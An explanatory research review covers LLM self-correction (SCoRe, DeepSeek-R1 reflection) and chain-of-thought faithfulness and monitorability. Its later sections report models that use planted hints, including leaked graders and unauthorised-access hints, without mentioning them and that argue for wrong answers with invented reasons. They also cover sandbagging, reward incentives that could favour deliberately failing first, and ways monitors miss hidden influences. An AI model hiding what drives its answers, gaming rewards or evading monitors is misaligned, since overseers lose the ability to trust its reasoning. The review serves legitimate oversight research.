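| Model and test | First answer (%) | Review, stopping when right (%) | Review with no outside information (%) |
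|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9 | 84.3 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5, CommonsenseQA | 75.8 | 89.7 | 41.8 |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5 | 97.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4, CommonsenseQA | 82.0 | 85.5 | 80.0 |

The gains in the third column are less impressive when compared with guessing. CommonsenseQA questions have five options, so guessing blindly after each rejection, without repeating an option, would correct half the wrong answers in two tries. That would raise GPT-3.5's accuracy from 75.8% to 87.9%, which is nearly the whole gain.

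Without the signal, every score fell. Huang and colleagues conclude that the models couldn't properly judge whether their own reasoning was right. They also suspect that asking a model to review its answer nudges it towards a different one, especially when the wrong options sound relevant. Rewording the request didn't help.

They also objected that reviewing takes extra computation, which could instead be used for more independent attempts and a majority vote. When several copies of GPT-3.5 debated one another's answers on GSM8K, they reached 83.0% accuracy using nine responses, while a majority vote among nine answers reached 88.2%.

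### Why copying corrections falls short

If prompting doesn't produce good reviews, the obvious remedy is to fine-tune the model on examples of successful correction. Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, tried this with Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash on MATH. For one set of examples, they followed STaR, having the model answer twice and keeping the cases where its first answer was wrong and its second right. For the other, they paired a wrong solution with a right one to the same problem. Neither set showed the model when to leave an answer alone, so they also made versions with added examples in which both answers were right.

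| Training examples | First attempt (%) | Second attempt (%) | Repaired (% of all problems) | Spoiled (% of all problems) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6 | 41.4 | 4.6 | 15.8 |
| The model's own successful corrections | 55.4 | 41.2 | 5.4 | 19.6 |
| The same, plus right-to-right examples | 53.6 | 54.0 | 2.6 | 2.2 |
| Wrong and right solutions paired | 52.4 | 54.2 | 5.4 | 3.6 |
| The same, plus right-to-right examples | 55.0 | 55.0 | 0 | 0 |

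None of these models gained more than 1.8 points from its second attempt. The model in the last row never changed a right answer to a wrong one or a wrong answer to a right one. Kumar and colleagues call this *behaviour collapse*. The model learns to give its best answer first and then changes little or nothing, perhaps just the wording.

The other difficulty is that the mistakes in the examples come from the model as it was before training, and the trained model makes different ones. As training on the paired solutions went on, the model got better at correcting a fixed set of old answers and worse at correcting its own new ones. Similarly, in programming, a Gemini 1.0 Pro model trained on pairs repaired 59.8% of a set of faulty programs by PaLM 2, compared with 47.3% before training, but reviewing its own programs lowered its score by 1.8 points. On-policy distillation addresses a similar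 mismatch by training the student model on its own text.

### SCoRe: paying for improvement

Reinforcement learning deals with the mismatch by letting a model practise on its own current mistakes, but it doesn't prevent the collapse. When Kumar and colleagues rewarded only the second answer, both answers improved but the difference between them didn't grow. A model can earn a high reward by learning to correct itself, or by getting the answer right the first time and repeating it. The two strategies can earn the same reward on the training problems, and the second is easier to learn.

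Their method, SCoRe, is meant to make correction the better strategy. The model solves a problem, then is told that there *might* be an error and asked to rewrite its solution. The instruction is always the same, whether the first answer was right or wrong. Training has two stages.

In the first stage, only the second answer earns a reward, and a penalty keeps the first answer close to what the original model would have written:

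$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\big[\, r(y_2) - \beta_2\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)\big]$$

Here $y_2$ is the second answer, $r$ is 1 for right and 0 for wrong, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the original model, and $\beta_2$ sets the strength of the penalty. The model has to learn to make the second answer different and better, because improving the first answer doesn't raise its reward.

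The second stage rewards both answers and adds a bonus to the second, equal to $\alpha\,(r(y_2) - r(y_1))$. The multiplier $\alpha$ should ideally be above 1. With $\alpha = 2$, the rewards are:

| First answer → second answer | Reward for the first | Reward for the second, with bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong → right | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Right → right | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Wrong → wrong | 0 | 0 | 0 |
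| Right → wrong | 1 | −2 | −1 |

The model now receives a lower total reward for changing a right answer to a wrong one than for leaving a wrong answer uncorrected. It would receive the highest total by deliberately getting the first answer wrong and then fixing it. There is no sign that this happened, as first-attempt accuracy on MATH was 60.0% both with the bonus and without it.

In one example of self-correction, the model had to find the remainder when 4 × 6 × 8 is divided by 7. It first multiplied the numbers to get 192 but wrongly gave the remainder as 1. On its second attempt, it replaced 8 with 1, the remainder when 8 is divided by 7, and got 24, which leaves a remainder of 3.

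#### Where the gains came from

| Test and model | First attempt (%) | Second attempt (%) | Repaired (% of all problems) | Spoiled (% of all problems) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, before training | 52.6 | 41.4 | 4.6 | 15.8 |
| MATH, SCoRe | 60.0 | 64.4 | 5.8 | 1.4 |
| HumanEval, before training | 53.7 | 56.7 | 7.9 | 4.9 |
| HumanEval, SCoRe | 52.4 | 64.6 | 15.2 | 3.0 |

The 15.6-point improvement on MATH reported in the abstract is the difference between a loss of 11.2 points from reviewing and a gain of 4.4, not a rise in accuracy. The model mostly learned when to leave its answers unchanged, since 14.4 of those points come from spoiling fewer right answers and only 1.2 from correcting more wrong ones.

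HumanEval is better evidence of repair. The share of problems repaired nearly doubled, although the model had trained on a different collection, MBPP.

Both stages seem to matter. Reviewing raised accuracy on MATH by 4.4 points with the full method, 2.2 without the first stage, and 2.6 without the bonus. The test had only 500 problems, though, so each reduced version differs from the full method by only about ten problems.

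SCoRe also did well in the comparison that Huang and colleagues had asked for, in which both methods generate the same number of responses. A vote among 32 independent solutions raised accuracy by 7.4 points, while using 16 solutions, each revised once, raised it by 10.5. Kumar and colleagues trained the model for only one round of review, so further rounds may help less.

### Reflection in DeepSeek-R1

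SCoRe treats review as a separate second attempt, while reasoning models review their work within the chain of thought, before giving a final answer. The best-known example is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a forerunner of R1, which learned to do this without being explicitly trained to. It learned by reinforcement learning alone, starting from the base model DeepSeek-V3-Base. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), it earned rewards only for right answers and for putting its reasoning and answer in the required format.

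During training, DeepSeek-R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and its answers grew much longer. At one point, its use of the word "wait" rose sharply. Partway through an equation, an intermediate version wrote "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here" and started going through its steps again. DeepSeek presents this as a strategy the model developed without being shown how.

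Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, checked whether the habit existed before reinforcement learning. They gave 500 MATH problems to the base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, and its answers already contained "Aha", "wait" and "verify the problem". In one answer about Pascal's triangle, it wrote that it was overthinking, tried again and gave the correct formula. Nearly all the other base models they tested also produced self-reflection.

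They also dispute what the growing length means. The original GRPO divides each attempt's update by its number of tokens. A wrong attempt with an advantage of −0.58 therefore gets a penalty of 0.00058 per token if it is 1,000 tokens long, and a tenth of that if it is 10,000 tokens long. This favours long wrong answers over short ones, so answers can grow during training even if the model isn't learning to check them.

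Liu and colleagues agree with the other account that R1-Zero reflected more often than its base model, so training made an existing behavior more common. That fits the earlier finding that a small Llama model gained more from reinforcement learning when it had first practiced checking and backtracking. This evidence doesn't support the stronger idea that reflection appeared from nothing.

The habit may not have caused the higher scores. Liu and colleagues found that R1-Zero's answers with reflection weren't necessarily more accurate than those without it. But a model may well write "wait" more often on problems that are hard for it, which would hide a real benefit. Such words are also a poor guide to whether a model is correcting itself. *Understanding Aha Moments* (2025) describes a replication in which the model learned complex self-correction without using them.

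### How often reflection changes the answer

Counting answers is more informative than counting the word "wait". In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) collected 3,427 attempts at mathematics problems from each of eight reasoning models, which had between 7 and 685 billion parameters. Another language model marked every place in the reasoning where an answer appeared, and people who checked a sample agreed with 94% of the marks. The researchers treated everything after the first answer as reflection and recorded whether the next answer differed.

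More than 90% of reflections confirmed the model's existing answer, whether it was right or wrong. In most cases, under 2% corrected a wrong answer. The text after the first answer made up 17% to 48% of all tokens and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 points.

The 2% figure understates how useful reflection is. These models' first answers were often right, so many reflections had nothing to correct. The figure also leaves out mistakes that a model corrects before giving its first answer. If a model writes 9 + 7 = 15, changes it to 16 and then answers 86, it has corrected itself, but the figure counts this as an ordinary first try.

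Even so, all eight of these models gained a little accuracy from reviewing their work, while the non-reasoning models that Huang and colleagues tested lost accuracy. Training may not explain the whole change, because the set-ups differ and the older models received a separate request to review a finished answer.

#### Most of the improvement is in the first answer

Kang and colleagues also studied what models learn from training on reflection. They took long solutions by DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-8B and cut them off after the first, second, and so on up to the sixth answer. Every training set had 28 million tokens, so the sets with more reflection covered fewer problems. With the Qwen3-8B solutions, models trained on the most reflection scored about 4 points higher than those trained on the least. Better first answers accounted for 3.75 points of this gain, and later corrections for 0.3.

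Choosing solutions that contain real corrections didn't improve the models' ability to fix a wrong answer either. The researchers varied the share of such solutions from none to all, and the models followed a wrong answer with a right one only about 4% to 6% of the time. Kang and colleagues suggest that long reflections help because they show the student several routes to the same answer.

Reinforcement learning had a similar effect. It raised one 7-billion-parameter model's first-answer accuracy by 7.7 points and the contribution of reflection by 0.1 points. For a 32-billion-parameter model, the increases were 4.6 and 0.3 points. This is what we would expect from Kumar and colleagues' account of collapse, because a reward for the final answer is the same whether the model gets it right at first or after a correction.

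#### "Wait, let me check"

The difficult case is when a model reaches 76, writes "wait, let me check", and gives 76 again. The unchanged answer alone doesn't make the check worthless, because a check that confirms a right answer also changes nothing.

A model's check of its own answer is useful only if wrong answers are more likely to fail it than right ones. Suppose 60% of a model's answers are right, and its check passes 95% of the right ones and 50% of the wrong ones. An answer that passes is then right with probability 0.57/(0.57 + 0.20), or 74%. If the model checks by repeating its calculation, it will probably repeat its mistake too. If 90% of wrong answers pass, the probability falls to 61%. If every answer passes, it stays at 60%, however careful the check sounds.

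One way to find out how much of the checking is decorative is to remove it. Kang and colleagues stopped Qwen3-8B as soon as it had written its first answer:

| Test | Accuracy, full chain (%) | Accuracy, stopped at first answer (%) | Tokens saved (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 97.4 | 94.4 | 49 |
| AIME 2025 | 70.8 | 65.0 | 23 |
| Average of five tests | 84.7 | 80.9 | 30 |

The 3.8-point drop in accuracy raised the share of wrong answers from 15.3% to 19.1%, about a quarter more errors, so some of the checks were useful. They were also badly distributed. On the easy problems of MATH500, half the text came after the first answer, compared with less than a quarter on AIME. The researchers then trained a small classifier to predict from the question alone whether reflection would help, and let the model continue to its third answer when the prediction was yes. That saved 24.5% of the tokens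 and lowered accuracy by 2.9 points.

### Training on critiques

*Critique training* teaches a model to review an attempt, whether its own or another model's. The model can learn from reviews written by people or a stronger model, or trainers can reward it for reviews that turn out to be right. The reward determines which part of reflection the model practises. Rewarding it for correctly judging whether an answer is right trains it to notice errors. SCoRe gives a bonus only when the model changes a wrong answer to a right one, so it also trains the model to fix errors.

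Getting better at one part doesn't guarantee progress on the others. For example, a model rewarded only for its verdicts could learn to tell that 76 is wrong without learning to find the missing carry.

A model that reviews its own work can also repeat its mistakes. If it has learned a false formula, it may use that formula both to solve a problem and to check the answer. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) make the same point about training rewards in their survey, *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*. Some methods reward a model for being confident or for agreeing with its other attempts. They warn that feedback becomes easier to exploit, and more prone to shared errors, as it relies less on independent evidence.

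Nearly all these results come from mathematics and programming, where a trainer can at least check the final answer. *Illusions of reflection* (2025) tested whether models repeat the same kind of failure after reflecting on an open-ended task, and reported systematic failures. Agents that act in the world have an advantage, because a failed command or a crashed program gives them evidence they didn't write themselves. Researchers are now also training agents to reflect, as in *Agent-Reflex* (2026).

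## Whether the reasoning shown is the reasoning used

A model's chain of thought may not show the reasoning it used. For example, a model that writes "wait, let me check" may not be checking anything. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) quotes an earlier definition of *faithful* reasoning as reasoning that "accurately represents the reasoning process behind the model's prediction". Even if every step is true and leads to the right answer, the chain is unfaithful if something else produced that answer.

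In *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) set two conditions for a single reasoning step to be faithful. The model's activations (the numbers that pass between its layers) must encode the step's content, and that encoding must help cause the output. Researchers can't yet check both conditions for every step of a long chain, so most tests of faithfulness are indirect.

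### Five properties that are easy to confuse with faithfulness

Suppose a prompt asks for 29 + 57 and also contains a note with the answer, 86. The model copies 86 from the note. Its chain of thought could still have any of these properties:

| Property | Question it answers | Example without faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Plausibility | Does the chain sound convincing? | "I added the units, then the tens, and got 86." |
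| Readability | Can a person follow it? | "9 + 7 = 15, write 5 and carry 1. 2 + 5 + 1 = 8. The answer is 86." (The steps are clear, but they lead to 85.) |
| Correctness | Are the steps true? | "30 + 57 = 87, and one less is 86." |
| Completeness | Does it contain every step a person would need to reach the answer? | A full column addition, with a subtraction to check it |
| Monitorability | Can a reader use it to detect a given property of the model's behaviour, such as use of the note? | "The note gives 86, and I confirmed it by adding." (The reader learns about the note, but no adding took place.) |

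Faithful reasoning can also be wrong. If a model omits the carry, writes 2 + 5 = 7 and answers 76 for that reason, its chain is faithful but contains a mistake. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) found no consistent link between faithfulness and correct answers across the models and datasets it tested.

Readability and completeness are easier to measure because a grader only needs the text. In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) had a language model grade both, and several leading models scored well. They recommend using the method to track how changes in development affect the text, alongside separate tests for models that deliberately evade a monitor.

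Monitorability requires less than faithfulness in one respect. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that does a long multiplication and leaves out 2 × 2 = 4. A monitor that knows this fact can still follow the chain, even though it isn't a full record of the computation.

### Doing the work or justifying the answer

A chain of thought contributes to the answer if the model would have answered differently without it. Otherwise, the answer may have been fixed before the model wrote any steps, and the steps only justify it. *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025) calls this *post-hoc reasoning*. An example from training is the solutions that STaR collects by giving the model the correct answer as a hint.

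Lanham and colleagues point out that post-hoc reasoning isn't necessarily unfaithful. A model could carry the 1 internally, settle on 86, and then accurately write that it carried the 1. The answer can also depend on the chain while the chain still misleads a reader. For example, the model might store useful information in its punctuation or choice of words, where a person wouldn't notice it. Showing that the answer depends on the chain therefore rules out only one way of being unfaithful.

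### Cutting and altering the chain

Lanham and colleagues used four tests, each aimed at a different explanation of why a chain might improve answers without being faithful:

- *Truncation.* Cut the chain short and ask for the answer. If the answer never changes, the missing steps probably did no work.
- *Added mistakes.* Put an error into one sentence, let the model continue from there, and see whether the answer changes.
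- *Filler.* Replace the chain with rows of dots. If accuracy stays high, the model may be using the extra computation for reasoning that it doesn't write down.
- *Paraphrase.* Reword the chain. If accuracy falls, the original wording may have carried hidden information.

One question says that 30% of a population own a television and that 24% of those owners have at least four. The model multiplied the two and correctly answered 7.2%. When the researchers changed the 24% to 20% in its chain, the model calculated 6%, which wasn't among the options, and chose 4.67%. The written number clearly affected the answer. (The paper describes 4.67% as the closest option, although 7.2% is slightly closer.)

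The main model had 175 billion parameters and was trained on human feedback. The researchers sampled 100 chains for each question in eight multiple-choice tests. In the table, a score of 0 means the change to the chain never altered the answer. The truncation score for AQuA, a set of algebra problems, is 0.44, so roughly 44% of shortened chains led to a different answer from the full chain, averaged over the possible cutting points.

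| Test | Truncation score | Added-mistake score | Accuracy without chain (%) | Accuracy with chain (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28 | 43 |
| LogiQA (logic) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42 | 43 |
| MMLU (57 subjects) | 0.12 | 0.21 | 68 | 71 |
| HellaSwag (text completion) | 0.12 | 0.23 | 71 | 66 |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96 | 96 |

The model relied on its chain of thought far more in some subjects than in others. Having a chain changed the answer more than 60% of the time on AQuA, but less than 10% of the time on three sets of science questions. How much the model relied on the chain had little to do with how much the chain improved its accuracy. On LogiQA, the chain changed many answers but raised accuracy by only one point, presumably because it introduced about as many errors as it corrected.

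Filler brought no gain, as in the earlier experiment by Wei and colleagues, and paraphrasing did almost no harm. These results make hidden computation and coded wording unlikely explanations for this model's gains, but the same may not be true of models since trained with large-scale reinforcement learning.

#### What an unchanged answer means

On seven of the eight tests, a 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer after reasoning more often than the 175-billion-parameter model. Lanham and colleagues conclude that larger models often produce less faithful reasoning. Their addition problems suggest why, since the answer was more likely to be the same with and without a chain when the model was larger or the sum was easier. A model that can do the sum without writing anything gets the same answer either way, so the measure partly reflects ability. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness*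 (2026) cites later work which found that such scores largely track a model's accuracy.

The result is also ambiguous when researchers add a mistake to a model's chain of thought and the answer doesn't change. The model may not have used the chain, or it may have corrected the mistake. The second explanation has become more likely now that reasoning models often backtrack.

All four tests compare outputs, and Lanham and colleagues had no independent record of the model's internal process to compare with the chain of thought. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) relays a similar criticism, that such tests measure whether outputs are consistent rather than how the model works.

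Datasets with faithfulness labels now make it possible to measure how well methods detect unfaithful reasoning. *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) compared several methods on five of these datasets, using a measure on which guessing scores 50%. With Qwen3, truncation averaged 61% and a language model that judged the text averaged 57%. The paper's own method, which reads the model's activations, reached 75%, which is still too low to certify that an individual chain of thought is faithful.

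### Hints that the model uses but doesn't mention

Turpin and colleagues introduced a different test in 2023. They biased the prompt towards a particular answer and checked whether the model's chain mentioned the bias. For instance, if the right option is (A) in every solved example, a model may choose (A) for the next question too. According to Lanham and colleagues, the answers followed the bias, but the chains gave other reasons and didn't mention it.

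The advantage of this test over truncation is that the researchers know one cause of the answer, because they put it there. They can check the chain against that cause, but they learn nothing about the rest of the chain.

Yanda Chen, Joe Benton and colleagues at Anthropic applied the method to reasoning models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 multiple-choice questions with and without a hint. The hints were of six types:

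| Type | What the researchers added to the prompt |
|---|---|
| Opinion | A remark that a Stanford professor favours one option |
| Consistency | An invented earlier reply in which the model had already chosen the option |
| Visual pattern | A black square beside the right option in the solved examples, and beside the hinted option in the new question |
| Metadata | Data fields about the question, one of which contains an answer |
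| Leaked grader | Program code that accepts only one option |
| Unauthorised access | A statement that the model has broken into a system, followed by the answer |

The test counts only cases in which the model switches to the hinted option. Some switches would happen without the hint, because a model doesn't always give the same answer twice, so the researchers corrected for chance. Suppose a question has four options, and with the hint, 20% of answers switch to the hinted option and 2% switch to each of the other two. Then about 2 of the 20 points are probably chance, and the hint probably caused about 90% of the switches to the hinted option. If the chain mentions the hint in 36% of those switches, the corrected rate is 36/0.9, or 40%.

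Claude mentioned the hint 25% of the time on average across hint types, and R1 39%. On the more worrying kinds, such as unauthorised access, Claude mentioned it 41% of the time and R1 19%. Unfaithful chains were substantially longer on average than faithful ones, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions. Both models also tended to be less faithful on harder questions.

#### More training helped, then stopped helping

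The researchers expected that a model trained on harder problems would rely more on its chain of thought and so mention more of what influenced it. They trained an earlier version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet by reinforcement learning on difficult mathematics and programming, rewarding only the outcome. Faithfulness at first rose, relative to its starting level, by 63% on MMLU and 41% on GPQA, a harder set of science questions. It then levelled off at 28% and 20% respectively, despite much more training.

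In another experiment, the hints pointed to wrong answers, and training rewarded the model for choosing those answers. The model learned to choose them on more than 99% of prompts. In most of the test settings, it mentioned using the hints in under 2% of its chains of thought.

On one question about which of four things increases cancer risk, the hint pointed to the wrong answer, fish. The model argued at length for fish without mentioning the hint. A chain like this omits the hint and also gives a false reason for the answer.

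Anthropic acknowledges that the set-up was contrived and that the questions were too easy to require a chain of thought. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes an earlier study that found three reasoning models, including R1, substantially more faithful than ordinary models, though the only hints it used were in the form of a user's opinion.

*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looks for unfaithful chains without inserting hints, by checking for contradictions in answers to ordinary questions. If a model argues that one river is longer than another, then argues the reverse when the question swaps the two names, at least one of its arguments can't be the real reason for its answer. Reasoning models did better on this test too, but weren't entirely faithful.

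### Repeating the hint test on thirty models

Anthropic stated in its documentation for some later Claude models that these models used such hints much less often, and in some settings hardly at all, which made the test uninformative. A 2026 replication found otherwise. It covered thirty models: ten Claude, ten GPT, four Gemini and six open-weight models. People designed the experiments, and an automated research system ran them.

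All thirty models still followed hints. Newer Claude models did so less often than older ones, especially when the hint was wrong, but still much more often than the documentation suggested. Of the different hints, the leaked grader had by far the strongest effect on Claude Sonnet 4.5, while a user's opinion had almost none.

When models followed a hint, all of them mentioned it more often if it was wrong than if it was right. The median gap was 34 percentage points. Right hints are harder to study because they can be tested only on questions that the model gets wrong without help. For most Claude models, that left between 11 and 83 questions per test.

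Part of the gap can also arise without unfaithful reasoning, because a model that gets a question wrong once may get it right on a second try without using the hint. The test would then record a switch to the hinted option with no mention of the hint, and wrongly count the answer as unfaithful. The usual correction for chance doesn't catch this, because it assumes that random switches spread evenly over the options, but these switches go to the right one. When the researchers removed every question that the model solved at least once in five attempts without a hint, the median gap fell to 19 points, but a gap remained for all thirty models.

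#### The judge changes the result

The figures for DeepSeek-R1 did not replicate. R1 followed wrong hints far less often than in the original study, and the researchers couldn't find out why. When it did follow a hint, it mentioned the hint much more often, at least when Claude Opus 4.8 read the chains of thought. When the much older Claude 3 Opus read the same chains, the rate of mentions was close to the published figure.

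A judge has to decide both whether the chain refers to the hint and whether the answer depends on it. The second decision often requires interpretation. Two careful readers could disagree about a chain that works through a medical question, notes that the leaked code accepts (B), and then argues for (B) on medical grounds. Without independent labels, nobody can say which reader is right. A faithfulness rate of 25% or 39% therefore depends on the judge as well as the model, and comparisons between studies with different judges mean little.

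The reasoning of many newer models is harder to check because their developers release only a summary of the chain. The replication had only summaries for the latest Claude models and all the GPT and Gemini models. Li and colleagues warn that a summary can leave out hesitation and backtracking and make the reasoning look more coherent than it was. The GPT-5.6 models often followed wrong hints and rarely mentioned them, but the summaries may have omitted mentions that were in the full chain.

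### Whether leaving out a hint is concealment

Omitting a hint from a chain of thought isn't necessarily concealment. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues, 2026) points out that no chain could mention every influence, because that would mean writing out the whole internal computation. Any chain has to leave out most influences, so the question is which ones were important enough to include.

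A hint may also influence the answer by making one option slightly more probable at each point, without the model ever representing the thought "I am using the hint". If so, the chain of thought omits the hint for the same reason that a shopper explaining their choice of brand omits the height of the shelf, which is that they didn't notice its effect. Calling this concealment assumes that the model meant to hide the hint, which the hint test can't detect.

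The objection is strongest for correct hints and for mild ones such as an opinion. It is weaker for the trained model that chose fish. That model knew enough to choose correctly without the hint, but the hint decided its answer, and its chain of thought gave an invented reason. This still doesn't establish that the model intended to deceive. Training rewarded only the answer, and the model may have argued confidently for it just because such arguments usually come before an answer.

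Someone who relies on the chain of thought to catch misbehaviour will miss an influence that never appears in it, whether the model hid that influence or had no means of reporting it. For this reason, some researchers now measure monitorability instead of faithfulness.

### OpenAI's monitorability tests

Guan and colleagues, who work at OpenAI, argue that full faithfulness is more than a monitor needs and may be impossible to measure. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) instead asks whether a monitor, usually another language model, can predict a specific property of the model's behaviour. It introduced 13 evaluations with 24 environments in all, of three kinds:

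- *Intervention* tests change something in the prompt, such as adding a hint, and ask whether the monitor can tell that the change affected the answer.
- *Process* tests use problems with only a few possible solutions, such as a proof that needs one of two theorems, and ask which one the model used.
- *Outcome-property* tests ask whether the monitor can detect something measurable about the result, such as cheating on a programming task.

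The score, called g-mean², multiplies two rates:

$$\text{g-mean}^2 = \text{sensitivity} \times \text{specificity}$$

Sensitivity is how often the monitor flags cases that have the property, and specificity is how often it clears cases that don't. The score is the product of the two, so a monitor with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity scores 0.72. A monitor that flags every case scores 0 because its specificity is 0.

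Intervention tests need an extra step, since nobody knows which individual answers the hint affected. Suppose the model picks the hinted option 50% of the time with the hint ($p_1$) and 20% without it ($p_0$). At least 30 of those 50 points must then be due to the hint, which gives a minimum share of

$$R = \frac{p_1 - p_0}{p_1} = \frac{0.5 - 0.2}{0.5} = 0.6$$

If the monitor detects the hint's influence in a share $\pi$ of the answers that match the hint, its sensitivity is scored as $\min(1, \pi/R)$. Detection in 45% of them gives 0.75. This score may overstate the monitor's sensitivity, because the true share of affected answers may be higher than $R$ if the hint also influenced answers that the model would have reached anyway.

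#### Length, reinforcement learning and size

OpenAI found that most leading reasoning models are fairly monitorable. In almost every setting, monitors given the chain of thought did much better than those given only actions and final answers. Monitorability varied by subject and was very low on Scruples, a test of reasoning about flattering the user.

Longer chains of thought were easier to monitor. Two large reinforcement learning runs did not noticeably reduce monitorability, and it rose early in the runs. This is reassuring, but there were only two runs, and OpenAI doesn't rule out a decline at much larger scales.

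Larger models do more computation per token, so more of their reasoning can happen without being written. OpenAI trained a series of models of different sizes and compared them at equal ability. A small model that reasoned at length could nearly match a large one that reasoned briefly, and it was easier to monitor. Choosing the small model means using more computation or accepting slightly lower ability, which OpenAI calls a *monitorability tax*. The size of the tax is uncertain because OpenAI trained each model only once, and one was a clear outlier.

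Asking the model a follow-up question, such as whether it had used the hint, also helped the monitor. Most of the new information came from the chain of thought before the follow-up answer rather than the answer itself.

Noise can easily distort these measurements. In one run, monitorability on a test of *sandbagging* (deliberate underperformance) seemed to fall late in training. Guan and colleagues later traced the fall to chance. The model had almost stopped sandbagging by then, but with 30 samples for each condition, some problems still appeared to show an effect. The monitor then scored poorly because it missed sandbagging that hadn't happened. The corrected method uses 60% of the samples to decide whether a problem shows a real effect and the other 40% to calculate the score. With this method, too few problems remained after about step 600 to report a score.

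#### A monitor can fail for its own reasons

A low score can also result from the monitor's errors. Li and colleagues had three GPT models judge whether DeepSeek-14B had correctly analysed security flaws in computer code. The judges saw the code, DeepSeek's chain of thought, its final answer and a reference answer. They agreed with human labels in 42% of cases, whereas always choosing the most common label would have matched 53%.

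In one case, the analysed model claimed that hidden null characters would make a program reserve too little memory. The judges accepted this claim, which was wrong because all the functions involved stop at the first null character. Two human experts with the same information agreed with each other moderately well, so the task was not impossible. The failure did not depend on whether the chain of reasoning was faithful, since the judges only had to compare the analysis with the reference.

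In an opposite case from the same paper, the monitor detected when a hint had changed a model's answer, but so did a simple rule that used only the final answer. The monitor's success was therefore no evidence that the chain of thought was faithful, or even that it had helped the monitor.

### Whether hard tasks force the reasoning into the text

Most failures in hint tests come from questions the model could answer without a chain of thought, and another group, led by Emmons, argued in 2025 that this explains the failures. The text can be a justification written after the fact if the model doesn't need it to reach the answer. But when a task is too hard to do without writing, the work has to pass through the text, where a monitor can see it. The group found near-perfect monitorability in its own experiments on such tasks.

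The limits on unwritten computation, and the large losses He and colleagues saw when they erased chains, make this view plausible. But it assumes that if a model needs the chain to reach its answer, it also needs the chain for whatever the monitor is looking for, and that may be false. A model might need to write out a unit conversion to diagnose a patient, but take the patient's age into account in a single forward pass without writing it down.

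Bürger and colleagues tested this with difficult classification tasks. In one, a model had to choose among ten thyroid conditions using 22 facts about a patient. They removed one fact at a time and measured how much it had raised the chance of the right diagnosis, sampling at least a thousand chains in many of the comparisons. They counted the chain as necessary only if the model had less than a 1% chance of giving the right diagnosis without a chain.

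In this group, the patient's sex systematically influenced at least 19% of Qwen3-8B's correct diagnoses, and a field labelled "query on thyroxine" (a thyroid hormone) influenced at least 24%. The chains of thought almost never treated either fact as relevant. The model couldn't have given these diagnoses without writing out its reasoning, so it can't have left these facts out because it was justifying an answer it had already chosen.

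The researchers then tested whether the two facts affected the diagnosis directly, without changing the chain. They took chains the model had written without seeing the fact, added the fact to the prompt while keeping the model's internal record of the chain unchanged, and asked for the diagnosis at the point where the chain had settled on one. If the fact acted directly on the answer, adding it this way should have reproduced most of its effect. It reproduced only about 7% of the effect of sex and 14% of the effect of the thyroxine field. Both facts therefore acted mostly by changing what the model wrote, in ways the text didn't reveal.

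This is a serious problem for the claim that necessary reasoning can be monitored. The evidence so far covers harmless influences in models of up to 31 billion parameters, and facts that sway a decision rather than plans that take many steps. A plan to sabotage a program, for example, may need long stretches of reasoning. Bürger and colleagues expect a property to become visible once the model has to spend enough consecutive forward passes on it, unless developers have put direct training pressure on the text or the model has learned to reason in a form people can't read.

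## Training that makes the shown reasoning more faithful

Nobody can yet check faithfulness directly, so trainers have to reward something they can measure. Suppose a model is asked for a sum and copies the answer, 86, from a note in the prompt. Trainers could train it to mention the note, to write steps that its answer depends on, or to write reasoning that lets a reader predict what it would have answered without the note. A model can do any one of these without the others. For example, it might mention the note every time, even when it did the sum itself.

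### Whether the answer depends on the text

Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, measured how ordinary reinforcement learning with checkable answers changes the chain. Their first score, *causal importance*, cuts the chain off after each token and makes the model answer at once. If $p_k$ is the probability that the model gives its eventual answer after $k$ tokens, and $p_T$ is the probability after the full chain of $T$ tokens, the score is

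$$\text{CIR} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T} \text{JS}(p_k \,\|\, p_T)$$

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are. Here each distribution has two outcomes, the eventual answer and anything else. The divergence is 0 when the distributions are identical and at most 1 when measured in bits.

Suppose two models write the same four steps for 29 + 57, and count each step as one token:

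| Steps kept | Model A: probability of 86 | Divergence | Model B: probability of 86 | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.79 | 0.95 | 0.005 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.54 | 0.96 | 0.003 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.19 | 0.98 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 0 | 0.98 | 0 |
| Average | | 0.38 | | 0.002 |

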